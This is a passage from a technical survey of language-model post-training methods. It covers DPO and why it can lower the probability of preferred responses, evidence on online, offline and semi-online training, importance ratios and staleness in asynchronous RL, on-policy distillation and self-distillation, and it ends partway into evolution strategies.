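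Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps adding new responses as the model changes. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these terms from off-policy and on-policy, which depend on whether the current model generated the responses. A system that constantly generates new responses but trains on them a few updates late is online and off-policy.

### Direct Preference Optimization

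Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the objective of RLHF without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, DPO, starts from the expected reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt this is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a target distribution

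$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The target is therefore the best possible model. It cannot be computed directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving for the reward instead:

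$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Like most reward models, DPO assumes that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in rewards matters, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Putting the trained model $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the loss for one pair:

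$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Computing this takes four log-probabilities, two from the model and two from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues reported results at least as good as PPO's on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The table follows one pair with $\beta = 0.1$. The middle columns give the change in each response's probability relative to the reference model.

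| Stage | Preferred response | Other response | Predicted chance of the recorded preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Unchanged | Unchanged | 50% | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | 10 times as likely | 10 times less likely | 61% | 0.489 |
| Outcome 2 | 10 times less likely | 1,000 times less likely | 61% | 0.489 |
| Outcome 3 | 10 times less likely | 100,000 times less likely | 72% | 0.335 |

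In outcome 1, the difference between the logarithms is $\log 10 + \log 10 = 4.61$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.46, and $\sigma(0.46)$ is 0.61. A 200-token response becomes ten times as likely if each token's probability rises by only 1.2 per cent.

### How the preferred response can become less likely

Outcome 3 has the lowest loss in the table, even though the model now writes the preferred response a tenth as often as before. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely.

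DPO can make the preferred response less likely. A language model uses the same weights for both responses, and the two often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower that of the preferred one. If every response had its own adjustable score, DPO's update would always make the preferred one more likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that DPO lowered the probability of both responses with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and pairs sampled from that model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and pairs from different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the preferred response became more likely. They attribute this increase to the larger model and more distinct responses.

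When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it, and the pair gives no information about which of those are good. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with three responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. A model that writes A 10 per cent of the time and C the other 90 per cent minimises the DPO loss, because it never writes B. PPO cannot reach this result, since its KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

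The example requires C's reference probability to be exactly zero. If it were merely tiny, a reward model that overrated C would fit the single comparison equally well and could lead PPO to the same result. In practice, the risk is still greater for DPO. In a small experiment with eight possible responses per prompt, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept them rare.

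The coverage argument for fresh samples is that stored data cannot correct responses they do not contain. If an online model starts writing a response missing from the stored data, that response appears among its samples, where the reward model can score it and the KL penalty applies. An offline model may drift towards the same response with no example in the data to discourage it. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods such as DPO need data with broader coverage than online methods do for this reason. But fresh samples help only if the reward model can accurately score responses unlike those it was trained on.

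### The 2024 comparisons of stored and fresh samples

By early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while products such as ChatGPT used PPO. Xu and colleagues compared the two on dialogue, safety and programming. For programming, they used Code Llama 34B and rewarded programs that passed tests. Plain DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while iterative DPO trained on programs sampled from the model and labeled using the tests. The results are percentages of problems solved, allowing five programs per problem on APPS and ten, selected from 1,000, on CodeContests.

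| Training | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| DPO on stored programs | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 22.4 |

After one pass over the stored pairs, the DPO model wrote meaningless code fragments, possibly because probability had moved to text outside the dataset. In the safety experiment, plain DPO produced safe responses 55.4 per cent of the time. Further supervised training before DPO on safe responses from the preference data raised this to 71.8 per cent, and four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9 per cent. PPO reached 99.5 per cent and was clearly more helpful.

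However, this comparison changes the algorithm as well as the source of the text. Iterative DPO used the model's own programs and still did worse than supervised training. PPO's success also depended on careful tuning. Its first version solved 18.0 per cent of the APPS problems, and it needed normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model to reach 44.4 per cent.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of where the responses come from in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their offline and online runs used the same loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO. Both also started from the same preference data, which the online runs used to train a preference model to label new samples. A larger model with 11 billion parameters was used in place of human judges. Online training reached a higher peak on all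 four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

To test the coverage argument, Tang and colleagues saved all the responses from an online run and trained a second model on them in random order. The second model saw the same responses with the same labels, but on most tasks it did little better than ordinary offline training, so coverage alone could not explain the advantage of online training. Timing also mattered, because a response is most useful when the current model is likely to write it. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses did not have to match the current model exactly.

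Tang and colleagues trained the original model on high-quality pairs generated by the final online model, but it barely improved. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the original model. When they replaced the contrastive loss with supervised training on the better response of each pair, training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training, so how much the order of the data matters depends on the loss.

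Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh samples are worth generating. One test rewarded very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, and another rewarded responses close to its usual length. They kept the size of each update fixed but drew larger batches of responses at a time, so more updates used responses from an earlier version of the model. These stale responses slowed learning when the best responses were rare, but made little difference when they were already common.

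They also found a separate benefit from pushing bad responses down. DPO does this even with offline data, unlike supervised training on preferred responses, and it did better than supervised training when the best responses were rare. In the experiments with response length, DPO on fresh samples beat both offline DPO and PPO. Fresh samples show which responses the model now favours, and the negative part of the loss quickly moves probability away from the worse ones.

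These experiments used models with at most 34 billion parameters, mostly far fewer, and were done before long reasoning became common. They are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the advantage today.

### Why online training helps without new information

A reward model trained on stored preferences contains no information beyond those preferences, and sampling from the language model adds no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. DPO treats the model's log-probabilities as a reward. If this implicit reward and a separate reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then offline and online training produce the same policy, however few preferences there are.

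In practice the online route gave better results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss and identical settings for both routes. For the online route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the stored preferences picked the best and worst as a new pair. The win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with online training, and this gap hardly changed with the size of the preference dataset. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training added almost nothing, so the advantage did not come simply from more training examples.

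One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline training has to find the policy directly, among many others that fit the data but follow no simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the language model.

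If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- **A reward for matching a human summary word for word, in order.** To judge well by this measure, a model would have to know the human summary, and could then simply write it. Online training gave no improvement.

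Exposure bias could also explain the first result, because a two-word summary leaves almost no room for errors to build up. The second result is more informative, because that experiment changed the reward but still required a full summary. Swamy and colleagues doubt that recovery from mistakes explains the benefit of online training, because a language model cannot delete what it has written. That objection is weaker for reasoning models, which can correct an earlier step in later text.

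### How fresh the samples need to be

None of these findings requires new samples for every update. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the current weights to the response generator, doing so once every $s$ updates. They call the versions between fully offline and fully online "semi-online". A verifier labelled responses to mathematics problems, and a reward model labelled responses to ordinary user requests. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, in per cent.

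| Training | New weights for generation | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 59.1 |

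The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the online and semi-online versions of DPO are hard to tell apart, while offline DPO is clearly worse. Semi-online training therefore kept nearly all the benefit of fresh samples. It is also easier to run efficiently, because separate processors can generate all the responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel.

The safe interval between weight copies depended on the task. Copying the weights every 100 updates worked well with the verifier. The same interval was too unstable with the reward model, although 32 updates were enough for a full pass over the 1,000 training prompts in that setting. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and their semi-online results are for DPO. They ran GRPO only on fresh samples because GRPO lacked a theoretical basis for using older ones.

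### Importance ratios

Large-scale reinforcement learning has to use older samples because developers reuse batches and run asynchronous systems, which generate responses while training continues. *Stale but Stable* (2026) treats the age of the responses and the mismatch between generation and training software as separate problems, either of which can reduce performance.

Importance ratios can correct for both. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the stored responses and $\pi$ the current model. For any quantity $f$, such as a response's contribution to the gradient,

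$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

Suppose the old model answered A half the time and B otherwise, and the current model answers A 60 per cent of the time. Each stored A then counts $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ times, and each stored B counts $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ times. The weighted average is correct as long as $\mu$ gives some probability to every response $\pi$ might write. Coverage therefore matters here too, because weighting cannot make up for a response missing from the samples.

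This correction increases variance. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences multiply. A common rule of thumb estimates how many fresh responses the stored ones are equivalent to by dividing the number of stored responses by the average squared ratio. In the example, the average squared ratio is $0.5 \times 1.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 1.04$ for one token and $1.04^T$ for $T$ independent tokens of this kind.

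| Response length | Stored responses worth one fresh response, if each probability moved from 0.50 to 0.51 | The same, if each moved from 0.50 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.04 | 51 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.5 | about $10^{17}$ |
| 10,000 tokens | 55 | about $10^{170}$ |

The problem is less severe for real responses, because most of their tokens are nearly certain under both models. But the table shows why an exact correction can be useless for long reasoning, even after a small change in the model. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies the same problem in asynchronous training, where stale responses can have very large ratios and make the gradient estimate noisier.

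PPO and GRPO avoid the multiplication by giving each token its own ratio and clipping it. The correction is incomplete because a token's ratio accounts for the choice of that token but not for the chance of reaching the text before it. Developers accept some bias in exchange for much less noise. Lanchantin and colleagues add that the proof behind PPO's ratios relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO uses a single advantage for the whole response.

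### Asynchronous training and the limits of staleness

The usual measure of staleness is the number of updates between the weights that generated a response and the weights now being trained on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this number into updates made while the response is being generated and updates made while it waits in a queue. A response with three updates during generation and two in the queue is five updates old. Long responses tend to be the most stale because they take the longest to generate, and they also have the most token ratios to multiply.

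Faster generation or shorter responses would reduce the first part, while discarding surplus responses from the queue reduces the second. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes a system that filters the queue this way. The system reached its best performance in 2 hours 54 minutes, sooner than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training.

Without correction, high staleness seriously harms training. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO lost accuracy on seven reasoning tests at a staleness of 16 updates, and its training collapsed at 32. The paper's method, Gradient Alignment Control, remained stable at both. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a staleness of 16, it averaged 53.7 per cent, against 53.8 per cent for training on fresh responses. Other methods designed for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

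*Stale but Stable* traces part of the instability to fixed clipping limits. A tight limit slows learning from the many tokens whose probabilities have barely changed, while a loose one gives the few badly outdated tokens too much influence. The paper's method tightens the limit only for tokens with unusually large ratios.

The limit depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that, for Llama models, training became unstable when the product of staleness and learning rate reached a roughly constant value. By that rule, if the limit is a staleness of 16 at one learning rate, it would be about 32 at half that rate. But the smaller steps would also slow learning, which could cancel some of the time saved by not waiting for fresh responses. Beyond the limit, training collapsed sooner at a higher learning rate, but more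 staleness had little effect on the timing.

The 100 updates that semi-online DPO tolerated in mathematics are hard to compare with the 16 that harmed GRPO. The two experiments used different losses, models and training settings, so 100 updates in one may have changed the model less than 16 in the other. The KL divergence between the model that wrote the responses and the model being trained on them would be a better basis for comparison.

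## On-policy distillation: a teacher grades the model's own text

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, but it gives only one reward for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. On-policy distillation replaces that reward with the probabilities that a teacher, usually a stronger model, assigns to each token the student writes. The student still learns from text that contains its own mistakes, but it gets a signal for every token, as in supervised fine-tuning.

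### Scoring one token

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher processes each response and supplies the probability it would have given each token at that point. It generates no text of its own, so it can handle all the tokens in parallel.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's and updates the student.

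The usual loss is the reverse KL at each token, estimated from the tokens that the student sampled:

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =", and treat everything other than 54 and 56 as one token.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if the student writes it |
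|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 56 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. A student that writes 54 gets a large penalty on that token and almost none on tokens where the two models agree. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage. The average penalty over the student's possible choices is $0.60 \times 2.48 - 0.30 \times 1.10 + 0.10 \times 0.69 = 1.23$, which is the reverse KL after this prefix.

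A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of that average. Sampling 54 shows that 54 was a poor choice but not that 56 was a good one, so the update raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their current values under the student. With the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the program could compute the average exactly, but it would have to transfer a very large table of numbers for every response. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes on-policy distillation in a training framework called Miles, including a sparse version that avoids transferring the full table.

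The procedure needs little new software, because programs for RLHF already penalise the student for moving away from a reference model. Thinking Machines replaced the reference model with the teacher and used no other reward. They scored each token only by its own log-ratio, although a token affects everything after it. Including the log-ratios of later tokens is more correct mathematically, but they found no practical benefit.

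On-policy distillation is essentially DAgger with a model as the expert, except that the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token instead of naming one, and the program usually discards old responses instead of adding them to a growing dataset.

### MiniLLM and Generalized Knowledge Distillation

Two methods from 2023 established the approach. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) minimised the reverse KL over whole responses with a policy gradient, so each token's score included the log-ratios of all later tokens. This made the gradient noisy and led small students to produce degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. Summing the log-ratios also favoured short responses, to the point where students wrote nothing at all.

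Gu and colleagues computed the current token's term exactly to reduce the noise. To keep the text sensible, they drew each token from a mixture of the student's probabilities (80 per cent) and the teacher's (20 per cent). They also averaged the later terms instead of adding them. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student scored 76.4 on an instruction-following test in which GPT-4 rated responses relative to reference answers, and its 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 79.0. Students trained on human responses, on the teacher's responses, or on the teacher's probabilities for human text scored between 73.0 and 73.7.

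That comparison changes both the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, made these separate choices with a method called Generalized Knowledge Distillation. One setting controls the share of training text that the student generates, from none to all, and another selects the divergence. Their students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion.

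Training on the student's own text worked better than training on stored text in summarisation, translation and grade-school mathematics. Averaged over student sizes, its gains over the starting model were 2.1, 1.7 and 1.9 times those of ordinary distillation, respectively. In summarisation, a student trained on 5 per cent of the articles, without human summaries, beat one trained by ordinary distillation on the full dataset.

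The best divergence varied by task. Forward KL did well in mathematics, reverse KL was much better for general instruction following, and intermediate divergences worked best in translation. The advantage of on-policy text therefore does not depend on reverse KL.

The tests that held the divergence constant come close to isolating exposure bias. But the student kept writing new responses, while the stored collection stayed fixed (about 5,300 solutions in the mathematics experiment). The greater variety of the student's responses could explain part of the gain.

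The compressed Qwen3 models described earlier suggest that the student may be learning to avoid loops. Chen and colleagues report that on-policy training with an added verifier reward cut the smallest model's share of looping responses on MATH-500 from 70 to 17 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 10.4 to 24.2 per cent, close to the uncompressed model's 27.2 per cent.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

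The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of six smaller models, the students. They first learned from complete responses written by larger Qwen3 models, then wrote their own and learned to match a larger model's probabilities. To test the second stage, the Qwen team took the same 8-billion-parameter student after the first stage and continued training it with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming prompts. Scores are percentages.

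| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the compute. But the 1,800 hours cannot include the time spent training the teacher, and the larger Qwen3 models had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning. For the largest, 170 steps of reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. A company that trains one large model and copies its skills into six small ones does save compute, but a developer without a strong teacher cannot save it this way.

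In the same table, distillation raised pass@64 from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning did not change it. Each competition has 30 problems, so each gain is one problem.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. They then raised it to 70 per cent with 150 steps of on-policy distillation. They estimate that reaching 70 per cent with supervised training alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much compute as the distillation stage, or 30 times as much if a teacher first had to write the solutions.

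This estimate extends a trend far beyond the data. The teachers also differed, with QwQ-32B writing the stored solutions and Qwen3-8B providing the on-policy signal. Supervised distillation can also exceed 70 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output reached 86 per cent, though DeepSeek did not specify how many prompts it used.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the training signal. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 gradient steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, and Thinking Machines estimated that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

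Both runs started from the same weights and reached about the same score, so the dense signal accounts for most of the speedup. But the second run depended on the first. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search that uses most of its compute to try out strategies, and distillation only copies the strategy that the search found.

The teacher's probabilities also make it possible to reuse prompts. In another run, the student trained on a single calculus problem, writing 5,120 responses over 20 training steps, and roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024. Repeating one prompt in reinforcement learning often leads the model to memorise the final answer. Here, the teacher's probabilities cover every step of the reasoning, and each new response reaches different prefixes.

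### Self-distillation

A developer without a stronger model can sometimes use the student as its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the student sees only the problem, while the teacher has the same weights but a longer prompt, which might contain a worked solution. If $c$ is the extra information, the loss is

$$L_{\text{self}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

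The method relies on the model being better at recognising a good next step with the solution in its prompt than at finding one without it. In the multiplication example, the student gives 56 a probability of 0.30. With the worked solution in the prompt, the same weights might give it 0.95, and training moves the student's probability towards that value. According to Cui and colleagues, self-distillation usually takes 40 to 60 per cent less GPU memory than distillation from a separate teacher.

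Cui and colleagues list methods that give the teacher extra information other than a solution, such as compiler errors or failed tests from the student's attempt. One method just instructs the teacher to be concise. The LMSYS experiment had a similar aim, and used self-distillation to teach Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reason more briefly. The model's performance was preserved, even though training included no reward for correct answers.

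A teacher that sees the solution can also be a poor example for a student that cannot. A student working on an unfamiliar problem needs to express doubt, check its steps and try alternatives. A teacher with the answer in its prompt has less need to do this, so it may give such text a low probability. Cui and colleagues cite work that found this effect, in which self-distillation suppressed expressions of uncertainty. This improved results on tasks like those used in training but worsened them on other tasks.

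Researchers have proposed different fixes. RLSD uses the verifier's reward to decide whether a token should become more or less likely, and the informed teacher only to decide by how much. SRPO applies reinforcement learning to correct responses and self-distillation to failed ones. AntiSD trains the student away from the informed teacher in mathematics. Some methods follow the teacher's signal and another reverses it, so the signal alone is not a dependable guide to good reasoning.

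### Adding knowledge in stages

An earlier version of a model can also serve as its teacher, which offers a way to train on new material in stages without losing old skills. Thinking Machines tested this with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well but lacked knowledge of the company's internal documents. Supervised training on the documents added that knowledge but damaged instruction following. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts. Scores are in per cent.

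| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The last stage restored most of the lost instruction following. Unexpectedly, it also improved the answers about the documents, although its training data did not include them. Thinking Machines suggest alternating the two stages whenever there is something new to learn. They report only one cycle, so the experiment does not test whether small losses would add up over many cycles.

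The supervised stage was necessary because on-policy distillation can only score what the student writes. A model that has not been trained on a company's documents will almost never produce the right facts, so the teacher has nothing to reinforce. The Qwen3 students, MiniLLM and the T5 models all began with supervised training for a similar reason. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues' compressed Qwen3 models solved no mathematics or programming problems before their supervised stage.

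### Prefixes the teacher would not write

A teacher model also has an exposure problem, because unlike DAgger's ideal expert, it can inaccurately grade text that it would seldom write itself.

The repeated phrases in MiniLLM show one consequence. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the teacher assigns a high probability to another repetition. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the text a high probability, but such text can still be bad when it follows a bad prefix.

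In one example, a question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, as credit assignment requires. The wrong final answer receives no penalty because it follows naturally from the reasoning before it.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on only the first 30 per cent of each response's tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30 per cent barely helped. The paper attributes this to the student's text drifting steadily further from anything the teacher would write. Late tokens may also teach the student less because they mostly follow from early ones once the response's approach is settled. Both explanations favour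 training more on early tokens, and shorter rollouts would also save compute.

The paper's remedy gives each token a weight based on how much the two models have already disagreed:

$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}\right)$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage of token $k$. The first token has a weight of 1.5, a token halfway through the total disagreement has 1.25, and the last has 1. A response that stays close to the teacher for most of its length therefore keeps high weights for longer. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the weights raised the average score on five mathematics and programming tests from 52.0 to 55.5 after ten updates, and from 55.3 to 57.1 at the end of training.

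### Teachers that are too far from the student

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. The position-bias experiments include three students, each trained with two teachers whose own average scores were 58.4 and 68.7. The table gives the students' average scores after standard on-policy distillation.

| Student | After 10 updates, 4B teacher | After 10 updates, 30B teacher | At the end, 4B teacher | At the end, 30B teacher |
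|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0 | 52.0 | 54.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.8 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.6 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

All three students learned more slowly from the stronger teacher, which scored ten points higher than the weaker one. The two larger students eventually did better with it, but by only 1 to 1.5 points, and the smallest did no better.

Similar models can also make poor pairs. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success: the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training, not just a higher score. Thinking Machines' mathematics run met both conditions because its teacher, Qwen3-8B, was built from the same base model as the student, with much more training. Thinking Machines chose this teacher, which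 is no larger than the student, over the 32-billion-parameter version because it worked slightly better.

A large gap between student and teacher may also make training unstable. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) paired a 0.6-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With standard on-policy distillation, the student improved at first, collapsed midway through training, then recovered but stayed below the teacher's 64.5 per cent. With a modified method, the student overtook the teacher. The modified method also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10 to above 41 per cent on AIME 2024 in 150 updates, compared with about 25 per cent for GRPO after the same number. The teachers had already been trained with GRPO, so this is another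 case of distillation copying what training on a reward had produced.

The standard loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities token by token, so both models need the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The developer also needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models because they return only text.

### When a verifier's reward is the better signal

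The distillation loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so it doesn't train the student to correct the teacher's mistakes. Direct evidence that students copy particular faults is limited, but one possible example is summarization, where large models sometimes make claims that are not in the article. Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with a reward from a separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary. The student then wrote more factually consistent summaries than its teacher, which was 12 times larger.

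A verifier is therefore the better choice when a program can check the answer and no available teacher is clearly better than the student. Developers training the strongest model in a family are usually in this position. A verifier's reward is also unaffected by differences that don't change whether the answer is correct. nrehiew notes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that in self-distillation, some of the tokens where teacher and student diverge most may differ only in style. A correct-or-wrong reward gives far less information per response than a teacher's grades, but it is less biased.

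A teacher is more useful than a reward on problems that the student almost never solves. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, GRPO gets no signal, but a competent teacher can still identify where each answer went wrong. A teacher is also useful when the reward is easy to compute but measures only part of what the developer wants.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) combined the two signals for a task of that kind, in which models answered questions in languages such as Korean and Thai using English documents. The objective was the task reward minus a reverse-KL penalty for diverging from a larger teacher, measured on the student's own text. The paper reports better overall scores for the combination than for either signal alone. Training on the reward alone sometimes reduced the share of answers in the right language, by as much as 27 percentage points, even though the reward included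 a term for using that language.

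## Evolution strategies: changing the weights and keeping what scores well

Evolution strategies (ES) make slightly altered copies of the model, score each copy, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. They need only these scores, whereas on-policy distillation needs a teacher and reinforcement learning needs the gradient of each response's log-probability.

### One round of training

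Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters this way, in most cases with 30 altered copies per round:

1. The program picks 30 random seeds. A seed is a number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time.
2. For the first seed, it draws one noise value per weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies the values by $\sigma = 0.001$ and adds them to the weights.
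3. The altered model answers the training prompts with greedy decoding, and a reward function scores the answers.
4. The program regenerates the same noise from the seed and subtracts it, which restores the original weights. It then repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other seeds.
5. It standardises the 30 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. It regenerates all the noise once more and adds a weighted sum of it to the weights:

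$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise of copy $n$, $Z_n$ is its standardised score, $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ is the learning rate (0.0005 on Countdown).

Suppose there are only three copies, with scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If one weight received noise of +0.5, −1.0 and +2.0 in the three copies, the average in the formula is $(-0.61 + 0 + 2.45)/3 = 0.61$, and the weight rises by about 0.0003. The same rule updates every other weight.

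Storing seeds instead of the noise saves a great deal of memory, because the noise for one copy has as many values as the model has weights. The program also alters the model one layer at a time, so it never holds more than one layer of noise. As a shortcut, Qiu and colleagues reset the random number generator at every layer, so the noise in different layers is partly the same. This made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

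### Why the update follows an average reward

Let $R(\theta)$ be the reward of a model with weights $\theta$. ES works on the average reward of the models around $\theta$:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \int p_\theta(w)\,R(w)\,dw$$

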